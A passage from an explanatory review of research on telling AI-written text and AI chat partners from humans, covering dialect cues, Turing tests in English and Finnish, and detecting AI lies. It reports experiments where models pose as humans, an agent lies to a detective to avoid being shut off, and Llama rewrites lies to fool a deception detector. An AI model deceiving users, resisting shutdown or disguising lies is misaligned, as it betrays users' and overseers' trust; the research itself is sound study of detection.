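Chooi connects this difference to the prestige of formal English in Nigeria, where avoiding contractions can be a sign of education. One objection is that the raters were probably young, and in an earlier study 87% of students at a Nigerian college used contractions in their writing. Another is that post-training might make any model more formal. Chooi replies that Llama 3.1 moved in the opposite direction. This rules out a universal effect, but other differences between the two models could still explain the result.

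One possible explanation is that Meta changed the example answers it used in training. The collections of English also differ in more than nationality, since the Nigerian one contained only written texts, whereas the American one also includes speech and fiction. Llama 3.1 shared bigrams such as "do you", "I was" and "and then" with the American texts, which may show that it became more conversational rather than more American. Chooi acknowledges both problems and suggests giving identical models to raters from different English-speaking populations. That would be a much better test than comparing two models that Meta trained at different times.

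The results for "delve" are even less certain:

| Texts | Bigrams containing "delve" | All bigrams | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| US English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

"Delve" was about four times as common in the Nigerian texts as in the American ones, which fits what Nigerians said in 2024. After post-training, its frequency rose eightfold in Llama 2 and sixfold in Llama 3.1. The larger rise is only weak evidence of a stronger Nigerian influence on Llama 2, because one more use of the word by the base version would have cut the increase to fourfold. Post-trained Llama 3.1, whose raters probably didn't include Nigerians, also used "delve" more often than post-trained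 Llama 2. Chooi rightly concludes that there are too few examples to settle the question.

### Whom readers suspect

Some readers now associate chatbots' style with people who speak English as a second language. For *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) interviewed 14 people involved in ICLR, a major machine-learning conference whose reviewers don't see authors' names. Reviewers said they used to take missing plurals, wrong tenses and long, clumsy sentences as signs that an author wasn't a native English speaker. Since ChatGPT began correcting such errors, they have looked for flowery language and words like "delve" instead. One took concise writing full of technical jargon as a sign of a native speaker.

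Some reviewers also trusted a paper less if it seemed to come from a non-native speaker. One realised during the interview that she had distrusted such authors for their grammatical errors and now distrusted them for using AI to remove those errors. "Damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" she said. Authors who knew about this suspicion tried to remove ChatGPT's style from their papers. They were less afraid that reviewers would object to AI than that the style would reveal their background.

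Lepp and Smith also analysed 76,453 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2024. Papers with more authors from countries where English is less widely spoken received lower ratings and more criticism of their clarity. These gaps narrowed slightly after ChatGPT's release, but most of the changes weren't statistically significant. The analysis can't separate prejudice from real differences in the papers' clarity, and the interviews show how some reviewers reason but don't measure how common that reasoning is.

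Experiments can separate a writer's apparent identity from the writing. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed Americans press releases with the names and photographs of invented freelance writers. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half of them by hand to include long words and wordy descriptions, which readers tend to associate with AI. In three experiments with between 272 and 334 participants each, they varied the freelancers' apparent gender, race or nationality:

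| Freelancers compared | Share judged AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Men / women | 42.2% / 35.3% |
| White / Black | 40.2% / 37.2% |
| East Asian / White American | 42.0% / 35.1% |

All these judgments were false alarms, because AI wrote none of the texts. Participants suspected men significantly more than women, but the difference between White and Black freelancers was not significant. The difference between East Asian and White American freelancers was significant in a simple analysis, but not when the researchers controlled for writing style. Wordy writing raised suspicion of both groups. If the seven-point gap is real, it amounts to a difference in response bias (c) of about 0.18, much smaller than the gap Castillo and colleagues found when Colombians spoke English instead of Spanish.

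Suspicion of AI use could still hurt a freelancer's chances of being hired. Participants rated their willingness to hire a freelancer at about 70 to 80 out of 100 when they were confident that a human had written the text, but only about 40 when they strongly suspected AI. Some of this gap may exist because participants more readily suspected AI when they already disliked the writing. The freelancers' nationality did not significantly affect these ratings.

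The experiment tested reactions to names and faces, not to the English that people from different countries write. An East Asian name doesn't imply that someone speaks English as a second language, and none of the texts were in Kenyan or Nigerian English. A direct test of Olang's complaint would compare how often readers wrongly suspect that AI wrote anonymous texts by Kenyan, Nigerian and American writers.

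Some suspicion of second-language writers may also reflect real differences in AI use. In *Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* (2025), non-native English speakers reported using AI significantly more than native speakers, even after the researchers accounted for ethnicity and year of study. But using AI can mean anything from checking grammar to generating an entire essay, and a teacher can't tell from this group difference which students used AI or how they used it.

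An educator interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) described a student whose programme wanted to expel her after a detector rated her work 98% AI-generated. The student said she had written it in Chinese, translated it with Google Translate and corrected it with Grammarly and a friend's help. If her account is true, the ideas and the original text were hers, but software produced much of the English wording that made her teacher suspicious.

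## Slang, dialect and local knowledge as tests of whether a chat partner is human

A suspicious person in a chat can actively look for cues, perhaps by switching to dialect or asking which bakery the locals prefer, while readers of a finished text can use only the cues it contains. Such tests have often exposed human impostors, but experiments in the United States and Finland suggest that some of these tests work badly against language models.

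### The Turing test and the imitation game

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing described a game with a person, a machine and an interrogator in a separate room (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*). The interrogator exchanges typed messages with both and decides which is the person. The machine passes this three-party Turing test if interrogators do no better than guessing. In a simpler two-party version, the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human.

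The three-party version is usually harder for the machine because, as with paired texts, the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person and can't call both human.

Sociologists have adapted the game to study groups of people. In their version, usually called the imitation game, a group member puts typed questions to another member and to an outsider pretending to belong. An outsider who does well has what the sociologists Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk fluently about a way of life. People normally acquire it by spending a lot of time with those who live that way. *The Native Finns and the Finnish Somali* (2018) reports that in earlier games, minorities imitated majorities better than majorities imitated minorities.

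Segersven, Arminen and Simonen (2023), in *Acculturation Among Finnish Somalis*, found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had difficulty imitating majority Finns. Wording can also distinguish otherwise similar groups. *Searching for lasting biculturalism* found that Finland's Swedish-speaking minority resembled the Finnish-speaking majority in values and experiences but differed from it in knowledge and linguistic style.

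In this research, judges have been most accurate when they relied on language, because outsiders tend to get the local style slightly wrong. A machine might reasonably be expected to make the same kind of mistake.

### A slang-using persona in American tests

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. Participants took turns as interrogator and human partner. Interrogators had up to five minutes to message a person and a machine at the same time, and the median conversation had eight messages.

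The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, and gave it useful background such as recent news. They also gave some of the models a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human:

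| Machine | Student interrogators | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |

Across both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it, so they identified the real person in 27% and 64% of games, respectively. The formula for pairs gives a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.9 with the persona and 0.5 without it. The negative value means that interrogators noticed a difference but interpreted it the wrong way round.

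A machine can seem more human than a person because, as Jones and Bergen point out, interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. GPT-4.5's slang-using teenage persona matched their idea of a person and contradicted their idea of an AI. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought it too rude or sarcastic for an AI. The human partners had no persona, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also posed as slang-using 19-year-olds.

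The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from slang, because the persona also changed the model's personality and interests. The researchers had picked that persona because it did best among five prompts in an earlier trial. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models could appear human but were less able to work out how.

Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, had argued that chatbots like ChatGPT were unlikely to pass because their developers aim for correct and exceptional answers, while ordinary people make mistakes. The results without a persona fit this argument fairly well. But a written description of a character was enough to overcome the problem, so such answers help people detect only chatbots that have not been told to act human.

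Interrogators most often cited linguistic style (27% of reasons), such as a typo or wording that seemed human, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Their verdicts were more accurate when they cited other reasons, especially how directly a partner handled questions and whether it lacked some piece of knowledge. One interrogator correctly reasoned that a partner was human because it "didn't know something that any AI should know". Judging partners by their knowledge can also mislead. Kabbach recalls a 1991 contest in which judges repeatedly took a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

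Interrogators mostly asked the less useful questions. In 61% of games, they made small talk about their partner's day, job or other personal details. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to make the machine abandon its instructions. Few did so, however, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen think models imitate such experiences easily because people have written so much about them.

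The students' advantage over the online workers looks more like a general difference in skill or effort than an effect of local knowledge. Jones and Bergen suggest that common ground helped the students, who could ask each other about campus slang or places to have lunch. But the students also did better against ELIZA, which almost any sensible question should expose, and they did better with nearly every type of question. The researchers had also told the models which psychology courses were running, something a prepared impostor might know. The students still chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over their fellow students in 69% of games.

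Even with more time, interrogators couldn't reliably tell GPT-5 or Llama 3.1 from a human. In a second experiment, 205 online workers chatted for 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. They chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and Llama 3.1 in 56%, but ELIZA in only 17%.

A machine that plays this game lies by claiming to be a person. Recognising it exposes only that lie, so the results concern whether people can tell if a human or a machine wrote the text.

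### The Finnish test

All of those interrogators were judging English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, chose Finland because they expected it to be much harder for a model to pass as human there. Models have learned from far less Finnish than English. Everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language, so the Finnish available online may not teach a model how people talk. Finns also use AI a lot by European standards, which could make them familiar with its style, and the Finnish Somali study had suggested that majority Finns are difficult to imitate. In a registration made before collecting data, Segersven and Henttonen predicted that judges would do better than chance.

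Thirty-six people, recruited through Tampere University in May 2026, completed the experiment. Each judged one pair of respondents while answering another judge's questions on the same screen. Judges could ask whatever they liked in Finnish. After every question they saw two answers side by side, chose the human one, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and explained their choice. They had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

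The researchers used ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write suitable instructions for itself, rather than inventing a persona for it. It produced a persona much like the American one, a young Finnish adult who chats casually, makes small slips and claims to be human. The researchers had to ask, but this newer model could evidently work out for itself what would make it seem human, an ability Bergen had found lacking.

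Segersven and Henttonen scored the verdicts with the identification ratio, a standard measure in imitation-game research:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A verdict with the lowest confidence rating counts as undecided. The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if correct and incorrect verdicts are equally common, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Because it reflects both accuracy and confidence, a judge with six correct verdicts and four wrong ones gets the same score, 0.2, as a judge with three correct, one wrong and six undecided.

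Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided:

(17 − 16) ÷ 36 = 0.03

The judges also gave 178 verdicts on individual questions. Of these, 66 were correct, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided, which gives a ratio of −0.02. Neither result differed significantly from zero, so the model passed and the researchers' prediction was wrong.

The result is imprecise because there were so few games. The reported average and spread give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.30 to 0.36 for the final verdicts, which corresponds to between 35% and 68% correct for judges who are never undecided. The experiment makes it very unlikely that Finns can identify the model reliably, as interrogators could with older models in similar tests, but they might do modestly better than guessing.

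The Finnish study also can't show whether Finnish judges do better than American ones, because it had no English version for comparison. In 15-minute games with GPT-5, American online workers were right 61 times and wrong 89 times. If none of those games counted as undecided, the ratio would be −0.19, which is within the Finnish interval.

### Why colloquial Finnish misled the judges

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 verdicts by the main reason that judges gave:

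| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Personal memories, feelings, tastes and routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or presumed abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the judges relied first on language, the only basis that clearly made them less accurate. The positive results are less certain, since the ratio for personal details was only just significant and the ratio for the models' abilities narrowly missed significance. The two researchers initially disagreed about the main reason in 39% of cases, which shows how much these categories overlap. Judges also chose their own approach, so they may have turned to style mainly when the content of the answers helped little.

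The most common linguistic cue was *puhekieli*, the Finnish word for colloquial or spoken language. Sixteen judges mentioned it in 23 verdicts, always as a sign of a human. Two of those verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided:

(2 − 15) ÷ 23 = −0.57

The more colloquial answer came from the machine in 15 of the 17 decided verdicts, so in this experiment it was good evidence of a machine, though the judges took it as evidence of a person. If all 23 verdicts fall within the 58 based on language, the other 35 have a ratio of about −0.2, so colloquial wording was probably not the only linguistic cue that misled people.

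One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. The first said not to worry so much about what others think, and to enjoy one's hobbies even if they are a bit embarrassing. The second recommended exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin right after turning 18. The judge picked the first as human, citing a missing comma and the casual verb form *mee*, roughly like "gonna" in English. Segersven and Henttonen use this exchange to illustrate how such cues can mislead. The judge had asked a personal question but ignored the more specific and personal content of the second answer.

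The same cue works against human outsiders because they usually learn slang and local life together. Someone who writes relaxed colloquial Finnish has probably spent years among Finns and so probably knows other things that Finns know. A language model can learn the wording from text without any of that experience. It usually writes formally because of its training and instructions, but it can also write casually. The judges seem to have been looking for the formal chatbot they knew, while the model had instructions to write casually. The real Finns had no need to prove who they were, and some may have written more carefully because they were taking part in a university study.

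Familiarity with chatbots doesn't necessarily correct this mistake. In the Finnish study, 83% of registrants said they used language models. In the American experiments, neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of language models consistently predicted accuracy. Most users see chatbots only in their ordinary helpful style, which is a poor guide to how a model writes when it adopts a persona.

Questions about experience might work better than questions about wording. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, ran a Turing test among rock climbers. The model got climbing facts right and used the slang fluently, but it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This seems to conflict with the American finding that questions about human experiences work badly. One possible explanation is that far more people have written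 about love or the wind on their face than about what a climber feels halfway up a wall. The climbers were also judging an experience they knew well. In Finland, verdicts based on personal details did slightly better than chance, and those based on the physical world did no better, so experience is hardly a dependable test either.

The design of the Finnish study may have helped the model. The researchers told it to make each answer about as long as the human's, because long answers might have given it away. An impostor on the internet wouldn't know how long the human's answers were. Matching lengths also kept the model's answers short when the human's were short, which left it less room for mistakes. Segersven and Henttonen say they don't know how much this affected the result, and suggest running the test with and without the length information. The American models passed without it, although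 a 300-character limit on messages also kept their answers short.

### Dialects that models write badly

Models may do much worse with regional dialects, which people seldom write down, than with colloquial Finnish, the everyday speech of a whole country. For *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026) tried using nine language models, most of them small, to write short exchanges in Bavarian, a dialect of south-eastern Germany with no standard spelling. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the best Bavarian, but it was still poor. Many of the exchanges contained only one dialect word, and some had the wrong auxiliary verb or gave a noun the wrong gender.

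Seventy-six active dialect speakers then rated ten answers, nine by GPT-4o-mini and one that a person had translated by hand. The scales ran from 0 to 3:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| How much dialect it contains | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Whether the rater would say it that way | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The difference is large for the amount of dialect but small for authenticity. Even the human translation scored only 1.8, and people from the translator's region rated it higher. A speaker from another part of Bavaria might therefore find a real Bavarian's sentence odd. The comparison is also rough because it includes only one human sentence, and nobody asked the raters whether a machine had written any of the answers.

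A native speaker checked 100 of the exchanges the model generated and found that 70% of the questions, but only 6% of the answers, were in Standard German rather than dialect. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the model had seen very few questions in dialect. If a chat partner had the same weakness, a Bavarian might learn more about whether it was human by getting it to ask questions than by reading its answers.

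The dialect of Mainz, a city on the Rhine, is a harder case. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026), in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, turned a dictionary from 1966 into a list of 2,351 dialect words and their meanings. The words include *Schimmes* (hunger) and *Bitzelwasser* (sparkling water). They asked 12 openly available models to explain the words, and then to produce each word from its meaning. They ran the same tests with English words:

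| | Mainz dialect: average | Mainz dialect: best model | English: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a word | 4.2% | 6.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 86.9% |
| Producing a word | 0.6% | 1.5% (GPT-OSS 120B) | 58.8% |

Giving Llama 3.3 examples of similar-looking dialect words raised its score for explanations only to 9.2%. The models knew very little of this vocabulary. The scores for producing words may be somewhat too low, because an answer counted only if it matched the dictionary's spelling exactly, and the dialect's spelling varies. For example, the dialect's name can be written *Meenzerisch* or *Määnzerisch*.

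Both studies tested models well behind the best of 2026, and neither staged a conversation. Bui and colleagues looked only at single words, and a model could write a passable message in dialect without knowing the rarer words. The studies don't contradict the Finnish result, because Finnish has newspapers, novels and millions of people who chat online, while very little text exists in the dialect of Mainz.

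### When a dialect is still a usable test

A dialect question can distinguish locals from machines only if locals answer it better. Bui and colleagues didn't test any people, and many Mainz residents may not know words from a 1966 dictionary, since the dialect has been losing its distinctive vocabulary for decades.

Suppose that 60% of residents can explain a particular word, and that a judge knows the partner is either a resident or a machine. Each answer multiplies the odds that the partner is a resident by:

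(share of residents who would answer that way) ÷ (chance that the machine would answer that way)

With a machine that explains 6% of such words, about the best result for Mainz, a correct answer multiplies the odds by .60 ÷ .06, or 10. A wrong answer multiplies them by .40 ÷ .94, or about 0.4. The other two rows show what would happen with better machines:

| Words the machine can explain | Odds of a resident after a correct answer | Odds of a resident after a wrong answer |
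|---|---|---|
| 6% | × 10 | × 0.4 |
| 50% | × 1.2 | × 0.8 |
| 90% | × 0.7 | × 4 |

With the weakest machine, a correct answer is strong evidence that the chat partner is a resident, but a wrong answer proves little because so many residents would also get it wrong. Not knowing the word becomes a sign of a human when the machine is the strongest one, as the American interrogators found with general knowledge. A judge who still took a correct answer as a sign of a human would make the same kind of error as the Finns who trusted colloquial wording, and might get no warning that the machines had improved.

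A dialect test therefore depends on knowing roughly what current models can do, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. A model with web search might also look up an unfamiliar word. Any model can add a dialect word or drop a few letters, so checking whether the dialect is right should be more useful than noticing that a partner uses it. But the reader of Arabic dialect tweets, who judged whole messages, could hardly tell machine-written tweets from real ones.

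The test also identifies members of a community rather than humans. Most people would fail a quiz on the dialect of Mainz. Such a quiz can expose a chatbot or a human who pretends to come from Mainz, but it is useless when the partner claims to be from somewhere else. Some people who speak a dialect at home type in the standard language, so a reply in Standard German is weak evidence against a partner's claim to be a local.

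### A judge who doesn't know the language

The judge needs to know the dialect too. Kabbach gives the extreme example of interrogators who know no English, but whose human and machine partners write only in English. The interrogators can only guess, so the machine will pass whatever it writes, even obvious nonsense to an English speaker, and we would learn nothing about the machine from its success.

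In the three-party test, interrogators who guess are right about 50% of the time. If they guessed with only one partner each, whether a machine passed would depend entirely on their response bias, or how readily they assumed a partner was human.

A milder version of the problem can arise between people who share a language. Kabbach quotes an online discussion in which someone proposed mentioning "that September 11th thing" because a human would understand the reference. Another user replied that most of the world's population probably would not. The first user had assumed that all humans know what was familiar to them. A judge who made this assumption in a real test could reject a human partner from another culture in favour of a machine trained on more text about the judge's culture.

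In the example Kabbach discusses, the interrogators know no English and their human partner knows only English. Kabbach attributes the test's failure to how little they have in common, not to the judge alone. The philosopher Saul Traiger had earlier argued that the players need a shared culture as well as a shared language. The University of Helsinki's imitation-game researchers also treat judging as a skill that includes knowing what to ask and how to interpret the answers (University of Helsinki).

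Shared language is necessary for that skill, but the Finnish results show that it isn't enough. A judge who knew no Finnish and guessed every time would have an expected identification ratio of zero. The Finnish judges scored 0.03 overall, and −0.57 when they cited colloquial language. Unlike the person in Kabbach's example, they could recognise colloquial Finnish, but they were wrong about who would write it.

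## Detecting lies told by an AI system

The Finnish judges were trying to identify which of their partners was a machine. People who use a chatbot or a coding assistant already know it is a machine, and have to decide whether to believe what it tells them. Very few experiments have tested how well people make that decision, and the most direct one took place in Italian.

### Why a model's lies might sound different

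Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, describe seven theories of lying between people. Several of them explain why a liar might talk differently from an honest speaker, but most of those reasons have no obvious counterpart in a language model:

| Why a person's lies may sound different | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Liars feel fear or guilt, and it shows | None established, though a model can imitate a nervous speaker |
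| Making up a story takes mental effort | Little, since a false word takes about as much computation as a true one |
| Liars have no memory of the event to draw on | Little, since a model can write vivid details of things that never happened |
| Liars avoid details that someone could check | Yes, if the model is trying not to be caught |
| Liars leave things out or dodge questions | Yes, for the same reason |

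If a lying model sounds different, it may be following instructions to be evasive or avoiding specific claims that could expose it. It may also be imitating human liars, who stammer and change the subject in the novels and court transcripts it learned from. Nerves or effort are probably not the cause. These cues are less dependable than human nervousness, which is hard to control, because people can rewrite a model's instructions.

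Theories of human lying are little help in detecting even human lies. Markowitz and Levine gave four AI models key writings on each theory and had them judge whether 700 statements by people were true. The models were right 54.5% of the time with the theories and 54.6% without them. The choice of theory mainly affected the share of statements the models judged true, which ranged from 32% to 88%.

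### An interrogation game in Italian

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) tested human judges at a science festival. Visitors played a detective who questioned two AI agents about a crime and then shut one off. Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told one agent always to tell the truth and allowed the other to lie. They told each to persuade the detective to keep it running.

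Players could ask each agent up to four questions, and neither agent saw the other's conversation. There were three stories: someone had sent an insulting email from a festival's account, someone had stolen a university's bank passwords, and a supervillain was impersonating a superhero. The lying agent could decide when to lie, so no single question was sure to expose it.

Over three days, players completed 415 games and identified the liar in 235 of them, or 56.6% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 61%). Guessing would give 50%. Players had to accuse one of the two agents, so a general tendency to trust AI couldn't have lowered their score.

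The lying agent's replies differed from the honest agent's in several ways:

| | Honest agent | Lying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Replies containing a hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions back to the player, per reply | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to pick the liar from these differences and from the use of ellipses ("..."). It was right in 75.6% of games it hadn't seen before. Questions were its most useful cue, followed by hedges. The earlier formula for pairs converts these results into sensitivity:

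| Judge | Correct | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 56.6% | 0.24 |
| A rule that accuses the agent using fewer words | 60.8% | 0.39 |
| Classifier | 75.6% | 0.98 |

The players' d′ equals the average Bond and DePaulo found for lies between people. Knowing that both suspects were machines, and that exactly one was allowed to lie, didn't make these players unusually good at detecting lies.

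None of the common strategies clearly helped. Most players asked both agents similar questions, which made no significant difference. Those who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. In 43% of games, players asked about a specific fact of the case, such as a timestamp. They were right in 52.8% of those games, compared with 59.5% of the others.

Players were less accurate in games where they made direct accusations, such as "you're lying". They did so in 37% of games and were right in 50.6% of those, compared with 60.2% of the rest. Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already made up their minds, and that an accusation gives the liar a chance to deny it convincingly. But players may also have made accusations because they had noticed nothing useful. The difference in accuracy falls just short of statistical significance in a simple test, so it may be due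 to chance.

### Where the traces came from

The comparison with the classifier is a little unfair to the players, because the classifier was trained on hundreds of games labeled with the correct answer, while players learned who had lied only after giving their verdict. Players might also have noticed the questions and hedges if they had first studied a few solved games. Candussio and colleagues conclude that players ignored these cues, but they inferred this from the players' strategies and low accuracy, since nobody asked the players what they had relied on.

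The lying agent's instructions may have caused much of the difference. In all three stories, it had instructions to "divert" when the detective asked about certain things, while the honest agent had instructions to explain anything it left out. Asking the detective a question is an easy way to divert the conversation, so the extra questions may show that GPT-4.1 followed instructions well. A model that lied for some other reason might answer directly and at length.

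The results come from one model, one language and three invented crimes. The players were festival-goers of various ages, and nobody recorded how much experience they had with chatbots. Some may have listened to the replies, since the game could read them aloud in a synthetic voice.

The significance tests for the cues also assumed that every reply was independent, although replies in the same game share a story and a player. The evidence for each cue therefore probably looks stronger than it is. This matters less for the classifier, which Candussio and colleagues scored by game.

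### Hedging in Chinese games of Werewolf

If hedging is a general sign that a model is lying, it should also accompany lies in other languages. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 150 games of Werewolf played in Chinese. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and pretend to be villagers while the group votes on whom to eliminate. All the players were AI models, 12 in total.

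Ordinary wolves hedged very slightly more than ordinary villagers. If we picked one speech from each side at random, the wolf's would be more hedged about 51% of the time, counting ties as half. Wolves also used more words expressing certainty, so neither a cautious nor a confident tone gave them away. The researchers compared roles because they didn't check which statements were false.

Wolves differed more in how defensive they seemed. Three Chinese speakers rated 392 speeches without knowing the speakers' roles. On a scale from 0 to 3, they scored wolves 0.42 points higher for explaining themselves too much and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy. The Italian liar revealed itself by answering too little, whereas the Chinese wolves defended themselves too much. This difference may come more from the games than the languages, since a Werewolf player makes speeches to a group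 and a suspect answers questions.

Five AI models guessed who the wolves were from one speech at a time, and were right between 61% and 70% of the time. Cui and colleagues didn't ask the raters to make this guess.

In another experiment, six models continued the same conversations, sometimes as villagers and sometimes as wolves told to speak like villagers, to test whether instructions alone could change their wording. As wolves, they used more words expressing certainty. A secret role can therefore change a model's wording without anything like nervousness, although the models' goal changed along with their role.

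Asking questions may be an even less reliable cue to lying than hedging. In *Helmsman of the Masses? (2024)*, eight students in China played Werewolf with older models and found them easy to recognise because the models kept urging others to provide more information. The students were recognising machines rather than lies, and a judge who took this habit as a sign of lying would also have suspected models in honest roles.

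Human players may also have found early models easier to beat. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (Shibata, Miki and Nakamura, 2023) reports that its agent did as well as average human players as a villager, but worse as a werewolf. Models have improved so much since then that this result shows little about current ones.

### Bad advice from an assistant

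In these games everyone knows that someone is lying, but users of an AI assistant usually get no such warning. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model. The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions. The fifth tested how much people still trusted it.

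When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally persuasive. Participants without feedback apparently noticed nothing wrong with a model that had argued only for wrong answers in four conversations.

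The model was also generally about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one. True answers had an advantage only when people were confident in their own position. This experiment tests reliance, and participants may have trusted a model they suspected was wrong because they knew even less themselves. But it is closer to ordinary use than an interrogation is. Checking answers against the facts helped participants.

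### One style of lying for six cultures

The evidence that human liars' wording differs between cultures is weak, but models might still have learned such differences from human writing. Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, tested this with Gemma 2, a small model from Google. They asked it to write truthful and deceptive reviews and opinions in English, Dutch, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. They told it to write as a native speaker from a particular country, with separate Spanish texts for Spain and Mexico.

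The deceptive texts were generally more positive and easier to read, with more present-tense verbs and more use of "he", "she" and "they". The truthful ones had longer sentences, more negative emotion, more past tense and more use of "I". Papantoniou and colleagues saw no noticeable variation between cultures. The differences between deceptive and truthful texts were larger than in human writing, where most of the collections they examined had no feature that reached their threshold for a moderate difference.

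Hedges were less consistent. They reached the threshold in only three of the 22 sets of texts that Gemma wrote or paraphrased, and in one of those they were more common in the truthful texts. This is another reason to doubt that the hedging in the Italian game is typical of AI lies.

A judge who expects local signs of lying could therefore misread such a model. Taylor and colleagues theorize that liars from collectivist cultures say "I" more. A Romanian reader who relied on that cue would tend to believe Gemma's deceptive texts and doubt its truthful ones. But someone who had learned Gemma's habits from Spanish texts could probably apply them to Romanian ones. Skill at detecting one model's lies might transfer between languages better than skill at detecting people's lies. Both effects are predictions, since no human judges took part.

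The experiment may also exaggerate how obvious a model's lies are. The instructions asked Gemma to use the linguistic markers appropriate to truth or deception, so it displayed signs of lying that a real deceiver would try to hide. Many of the reviews were of products and places with invented names, so there were no facts for Gemma to tell the truth or lie about. The uniform style is better evidence of what Gemma had learned about how liars write than of how it would lie to a user.

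Training on human lies didn't help models much with Gemma's reviews. Papantoniou and colleagues trained several models on English collections of human truths and lies, then tested them on these reviews. The models' accuracy was mostly close to or below that of a simple baseline.

### Lies that a model rewrites

People can also use a model to disguise their own lies. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and Meta's Llama 3.3 to rewrite short personal accounts in English so that a program trained to detect lies would mistake a lie for the truth, or the truth for a lie. Each had up to ten attempts, saw the program's classification after every one, and had to preserve the meaning.

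| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that passed as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |

To make a lie seem true, people shifted from words about thinking towards words about seeing, hearing and feeling, in line with theories of lying. They did the reverse to make a truth seem false. Llama made accounts sound more truthful in both cases. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that post-training for honest, helpful answers may have left it without a good model of how deceptive writing sounds.

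Even when the researchers only asked Llama to paraphrase the lies, 35.4% passed as true, compared with 53.8% on its first attempt when they asked it to fool the program. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a false insurance claim might therefore remove signs of lying without meaning to.

These results concern one program's verdicts, and the researchers didn't test whether the rewritten lies would fool people. They also started with accounts that the program had classified correctly and confidently, so any change would probably have moved some of them towards the opposite verdict.

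Differences between the tasks may explain why Llama succeeded while GPT-4.1 left traces in the Italian game. Llama had a complete account to work from and feedback on each attempt, while GPT-4.1 had to improvise answers for a detective and had instructions to divert. Some of these traces may therefore be signs of evading questions, which a polished written lie would lack.

Researchers can also look for signs of deception inside the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and Yoo (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama and Qwen models while the models argued for true or false answers. The best classifiers were over 90% accurate, but those for the smallest models did no better than chance. This method doesn't depend on a judge's sense of what is polite, but people chatting with a commercial assistant can't use it.

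### When hedging is ordinary politeness

There appears to be no published experiment in which people from two cultures judged the same lying model, so we can only infer whether people elsewhere would notice or misread the traces from the Italian game.

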